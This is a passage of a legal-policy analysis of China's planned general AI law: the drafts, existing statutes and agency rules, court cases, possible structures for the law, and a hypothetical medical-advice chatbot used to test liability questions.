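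Version 1.0 also contains drafting errors. Its general penalty clause covers breaches of Articles 34 to 51 but omits Article 33, which requires testing a system before release. The penalty for working without a permit refers to Article 32, which covers answering questions from the public. Such errors are normal in an early text, and the team has revised its bill several times. Akin Gump's *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023) recorded the first update within a month. Version 2.0 added detail on open-source AI and intellectual property, according to Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024). It also proposed tax credits for safety spending, and it proposed special AI zones whose host cities would have more freedom to set their own rules.

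The latest version, *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, came out in English in June 2025. It adds a safe harbour for generative AI, protection for whistleblowers, rights for end users and more support for small companies, and it proposes checks on whether new and existing laws still fit the technology. It keeps the permits and the negative list, but moves towards the other team's position on liability and the treatment of small companies. The gap between the two families of drafts is now narrower than it was in early 2024.

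### Wu and the drafting teams

Wu Shenkuo is not among the seven drafters whom Zhang and colleagues list for the Scholars' Draft, or among the 30 creators of version 3.0, where the only person surnamed Wu is "Wu, Lance Fan". The version 3.0 list includes a "Wang, Xiang", which is also the name of the legislature's spokesman on the Cybersecurity Law. The drafter is much more likely to be the Xiang Wang of the National Information Center who co-wrote the article by Wang and colleagues, because the names of all five of that article's authors appear on the list.

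Wu's involvement in the earlier versions of the Model Law is harder to check. Version 1.0 names a CASS research group but not its members, and no full list of the experts behind version 2.0 has turned up. Twenty academies and universities were involved in version 2.0, so Wu could have contributed to it. The search also found no comment by Wu on either draft, so there is no basis for placing him in either camp.

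## How a general law would fit with existing rules

Three statutes, several sets of ministry-level rules and some local regulations already apply to AI companies in China. All of them would stay in force alongside a general AI law unless that law repealed them.

### The rules in force

The three statutes are the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, which HKU's *China AI Governance Triangle* (2025) groups together. None of them is specific to AI. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires companies that run networks to secure them and deal with illegal content. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires anyone who processes data to protect it according to its importance. The Personal Information Protection Law, also of 2021, requires a legal basis, most often consent, for handling personal information, and sets stricter conditions for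 sensitive information such as health records.

On 28 October 2025 the Standing Committee amended the Cybersecurity Law with effect from 1 January 2026, as Xu (2025) reported in *Regulating AI and Strengthening Legal Liability*. The new Article 20 is the law's first provision on AI. It places no specific duty on companies, so its main legal use is probably to support agency rules that do. Agencies need a basis in higher law to impose new duties on companies, and Article 20 gives them one that mentions AI by name.

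The amendment also raised penalties for a range of violations, according to an analysis that NPC Observer recommends in *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*. This affects AI companies because the generative AI measures rely on the Cybersecurity Law and other statutes for their penalties. The legislature can therefore raise the penalties for some breaches without amending the measures. The amendment was also less rushed than its two quick reviews suggest, since NPC Observer records it on the Standing Committee's yearly plans for both 2024 and 2025.

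Below the statutes are four sets of rules from the cyberspace regulator and other agencies:

- The provisions on recommendation algorithms (2022) require services that rank or push content to let users switch off personalised recommendations. Services able to influence public opinion must file their algorithms with the regulator.
- The provisions on deep synthesis (2023), which cover software that generates or alters faces, voices, images and text, require providers to verify users' identities and to label content that could mislead the public.
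- The generative AI measures (生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法, 2023) apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must use lawfully obtained training data, protect what users type in, handle complaints and remove illegal output.
- The labelling rules (2025) require a visible label on AI-generated content and a hidden mark in the file's metadata.

These rules depend on one another. The generative AI measures refer to the deep synthesis provisions for labelling (Article 12), to the algorithm provisions for filing (Article 17) and to the statutes for penalties (Article 21). In an official question-and-answer document, the regulators described the measures as a way to carry out the three statutes above and a law on scientific progress. If legislators repealed one of these texts, they would have to amend the references to it in the others.

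Chinese agencies are still issuing new AI rules. On 10 April 2026 the cyberspace regulator and four other agencies issued measures on "anthropomorphic" AI services, such as companion chatbots. A University of Cologne blog post describes the measures as narrow, covering only services that provide sustained emotional interaction.

Many of the local AI regulations reported in 2026 are not yet law. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed theirs in 2022. In October 2026, according to 瞭望 (*Outlook*), Guangzhou's draft was approaching a third review, and those of Jiangsu province and the cities of Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen had reached a first. Hangzhou and Guangdong province had only consulted the public. The drafts mostly promote industry, but they also gather national requirements, such as algorithm filing and labelling, in one place. Some go further. Jiangsu's draft would entitle people to an understandable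 explanation of algorithmic decisions that may affect their interests in fields such as health care, finance and justice. Hangzhou's includes a clause against companies using AI as a pretext for malicious layoffs.

But local congresses cannot fill every gap. The people 瞭望 interviewed said liability, citizens' rights and governance across regions needed national law. The case for national law on liability is also a formal one, because China's Legislation Law reserves the basic rules of civil law for statutes.

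### Wu's article of 2019

A short search under Wu's name found no remarks on the generative AI measures, the amended Cybersecurity Law, or how a general law should relate to either. It did find *数据安全视域下的人工智能风险应对研究*, an article on AI risk and data security that Wu Shenkuo and Shi Jiali (吴沈括、石嘉黎, 2019) published in a journal of Northwestern Polytechnical University.

The article begins with the ways people can misuse or damage data, using pattern recognition as its main example. It then compares how existing rules respond to such acts with what the rules should be, and advises companies to strengthen their own precautions. "Criminal legislation" is one of its four keywords.

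So Wu was writing about AI and legislation well before the State Council first put an AI law on its plan. But the article is older than all the AI-specific rules above and the data security and personal information laws of 2021. Someone who wanted new rules on data risks in 2019 might think that the 2021 laws supplied them or fell short, and the article doesn't show which view Wu holds now.

### Court cases as evidence of gaps

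Any large gaps in the existing rules should show up in court disputes. Zhang (2026) reported in *Surge in AI-related court cases fuels calls for China to clarify its laws* that Chinese courts were dealing with a surge of AI cases and that experts said the lack of a unified framework was hampering the response.

The article's leading example does not support the experts very well. A financial technology company in Hangzhou employed a worker surnamed Zhou to check the accuracy of answers from AI models. It told Zhou that AI could do the job, offered a demotion with lower pay, and dismissed Zhou for refusing. Chinese employment law allows dismissal after a "material change in objective circumstances", and the court held that replacing someone to save money did not qualify. The technology was new, but the court applied an existing legal test. It also presented the judgment as an example for future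 cases.

A rising number of cases is weak evidence by itself. Disputes will increase as more people use AI, even if the law is clear, and many will be about facts rather than law. Better evidence would be courts reaching opposite results on similar facts, or turning claimants away because no rule applied. This would most likely appear in new kinds of dispute, such as one over the unauthorised use of another company's model structure and parameters, which the law firm Zhong Lun's report *人工智能3.0* (2025) calls the first of its kind in China.

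Courts can also narrow gaps themselves. By September 2026 the Supreme People's Court had issued guidelines on AI disputes, which Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University explained in China Daily's *Legal guidelines 'seat belt' for artificial intelligence use* (2026). Under the guidelines, anyone who makes a digital replica of a person needs that person's authorisation. When a car with driver-assistance features crashes, the driver, manufacturer and seller share liability. In general, a company is liable for infringement only if it was at fault.

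This weakens the claim that only a general law can make liability clearer. But the Scholars' Draft would reverse the burden of proof for critical AI, which the court cannot do through guidelines. Under the Civil Code, the injured person normally has to prove fault, and a defendant has to prove it was not at fault only where a statute requires it. Courts also cannot create a licence or decide which ministry should inspect a model before its release. The strongest argument for a statute is that it can do things like these, and the number of lawsuits has little bearing on that.

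### Three possible relations

A general law could provide a framework for the existing rules, replace them or supplement them. The legal consequences depend mostly on two principles in the Legislation Law. A higher-ranking rule prevails over a lower one. Between rules of the same rank from the same body, a specific provision prevails over a general one, and a newer provision over an older one.

A framework law would set out principles, divide powers and leave the detail to sector rules. Zhang Linghan's proposal for a law of "general provisions" comes close to this. The generative AI measures could remain, ranking below the new law. If the two conflicted, the statute would prevail even though the measures are more specific, because the preference for specific provisions does not place a ministry's rule above a statute. For example, if the framework exempted small companies from filing, the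 filing duty in the measures would no longer bind them. Agencies would need to revise their rules quickly, or companies would have to work out which duties still applied.

Conflicts with other statutes would be harder to resolve. Suppose the AI law let companies train models on publicly available personal information under looser conditions than the Personal Information Protection Law allows. The AI law would be newer and more specific about AI, but the older law would be more specific about personal information. When a new general provision conflicts with an old specific one and it is unclear which applies, the Standing Committee has to decide. A clause stating which law prevails would avoid the problem. The legislature can also adjust older statutes to match, as it did when it used the 2025 amendment to bring the Cybersecurity Law closer to the Civil Code and the personal information law,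 according to Xinhua's *Draft law amendment highlights AI safety, development* (2025).

A code would move the rules on algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI and labelling into one statute and repeal the originals, which would remove conflicts between the new law and the old AI rules. The Civil Code did this on a larger scale when it replaced nine earlier statutes in 2021. Courts could base judgments directly on the code's duties, which they cannot always do with departmental rules. But changing even a labelling format might require a legislative vote. A code would also need transitional provisions, or companies might have to file again for services they had already registered. It could not sensibly absorb the three statutes, which apply to every hospital, bank and shop that keeps customer data, so the question of which statute prevails would remain.

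A law that only closed gaps would leave the present rules unchanged and add what they lack, perhaps on liability and on the division of responsibility between the company that trains a model and the company that sells a service built on it. It would still outrank departmental rules, but fewer conflicts would arise because it would mostly address matters they do not cover. Its liability rules would normally prevail over those of the Civil Code, because the Code gives way to special provisions in other statutes. This would be the easiest law to draft, but it would do little about overlapping supervision. It resembles Zhi Zhenfeng's near-term priorities, which China Daily published in English in *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026).

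Liu Taizong, who heads the department for economic crime at the Supreme People's Procuratorate, came closest to stating an official preference among the three in November 2026. China Daily's *Legal system must keep pace with AI growth* (2026) quoted Liu as promising to help develop "legal frameworks in the AI field, such as the AI law". That wording treats the AI law as one framework among several, which fits a code less well than the other two options. But it was a passing remark by a prosecutor at a conference.

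### A medical-advice chatbot

Suppose a company offers the public a chatbot that answers questions about symptoms and medicines. The company did not train the model and uses it through another firm's programming interface. One user follows the chatbot's advice, takes too much of a drug and falls seriously ill.

The generative AI measures clearly apply, because the service is open to the public. They would not apply to the same software if a hospital offered it only to its own staff. The company must take effective steps to make its output more accurate and reliable (Article 4), and must state the service's intended users and purposes (Article 10). It may not collect unnecessary personal information (Article 11). The stricter conditions for sensitive information also apply, because users will describe their illnesses. The labelling rules cover text as well as images. The April 2026 measures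 on anthropomorphic services probably do not apply, unless the chatbot also acts as a companion.

It is less certain whether the company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm. Article 17 requires both only from services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability" (舆论属性或者社会动员能力). Private conversations about a rash do not clearly fit that description, though a cautious company would file anyway.

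Health law adds a further limit, since 2022 rules on supervising online diagnosis forbid AI software from replacing a doctor in a consultation. A chatbot that explains what a drug is for seems to be allowed, but one that tells a particular patient how much to take may well not be. The company cannot avoid the issue by calling its service "information", because Article 23 of the generative AI measures preserves any licence requirements in other laws.

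Several things remain unsettled after the overdose:

- **Fault.** The measures do not specify how accurate medical answers must be. A court could treat a failure to test the chatbot as evidence of carelessness, but the user would normally have to prove that failure, and the test records are in the company's hands.
- **The responsible company.** Article 22 counts a firm that supplies generative AI through a programming interface as a provider. Both companies therefore have duties under the measures, which do not explain how the two should divide the responsibility.
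- **The lead agency.** Article 16 names eight kinds of authority that supervise generative AI, from the cyberspace regulator to the press authorities. The list is open-ended, but the health authorities are not on it, and they were not among the seven agencies that issued the measures.
- **The penalty.** If no statute or State Council regulation covers the breach, Article 21 allows a warning, public criticism or an order to correct the problem. In serious cases, or if the company refuses to comply, the authorities can order it to suspend the service.

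A framework law with a governance layer like Dai Xin's could immediately settle which agency leads and let the health authority set accuracy standards. Until it did, though, the user would be in much the same position in court as today.

A code would put the company's AI duties in one statute and might add a fine for inadequate testing. Its usefulness would depend on whether it had a good chapter on medicine. If the code only repeated the present duty to improve accuracy, it would give a vague rule higher legal rank without making it clearer.

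A law that closes gaps in the existing rules could help the user most directly. It could require the company to prove that it had tested the chatbot properly, and could set out when the model's supplier shares liability. The health authority and the cyberspace regulator might still disagree about which of them should investigate.

The framework and gap-closing approaches are easy to combine. In this case, a combination looks better than either alone, because the framework approach would name the lead agency and the gap-closing approach would help the user in court. Accuracy standards could stay in the health authority's own rules.
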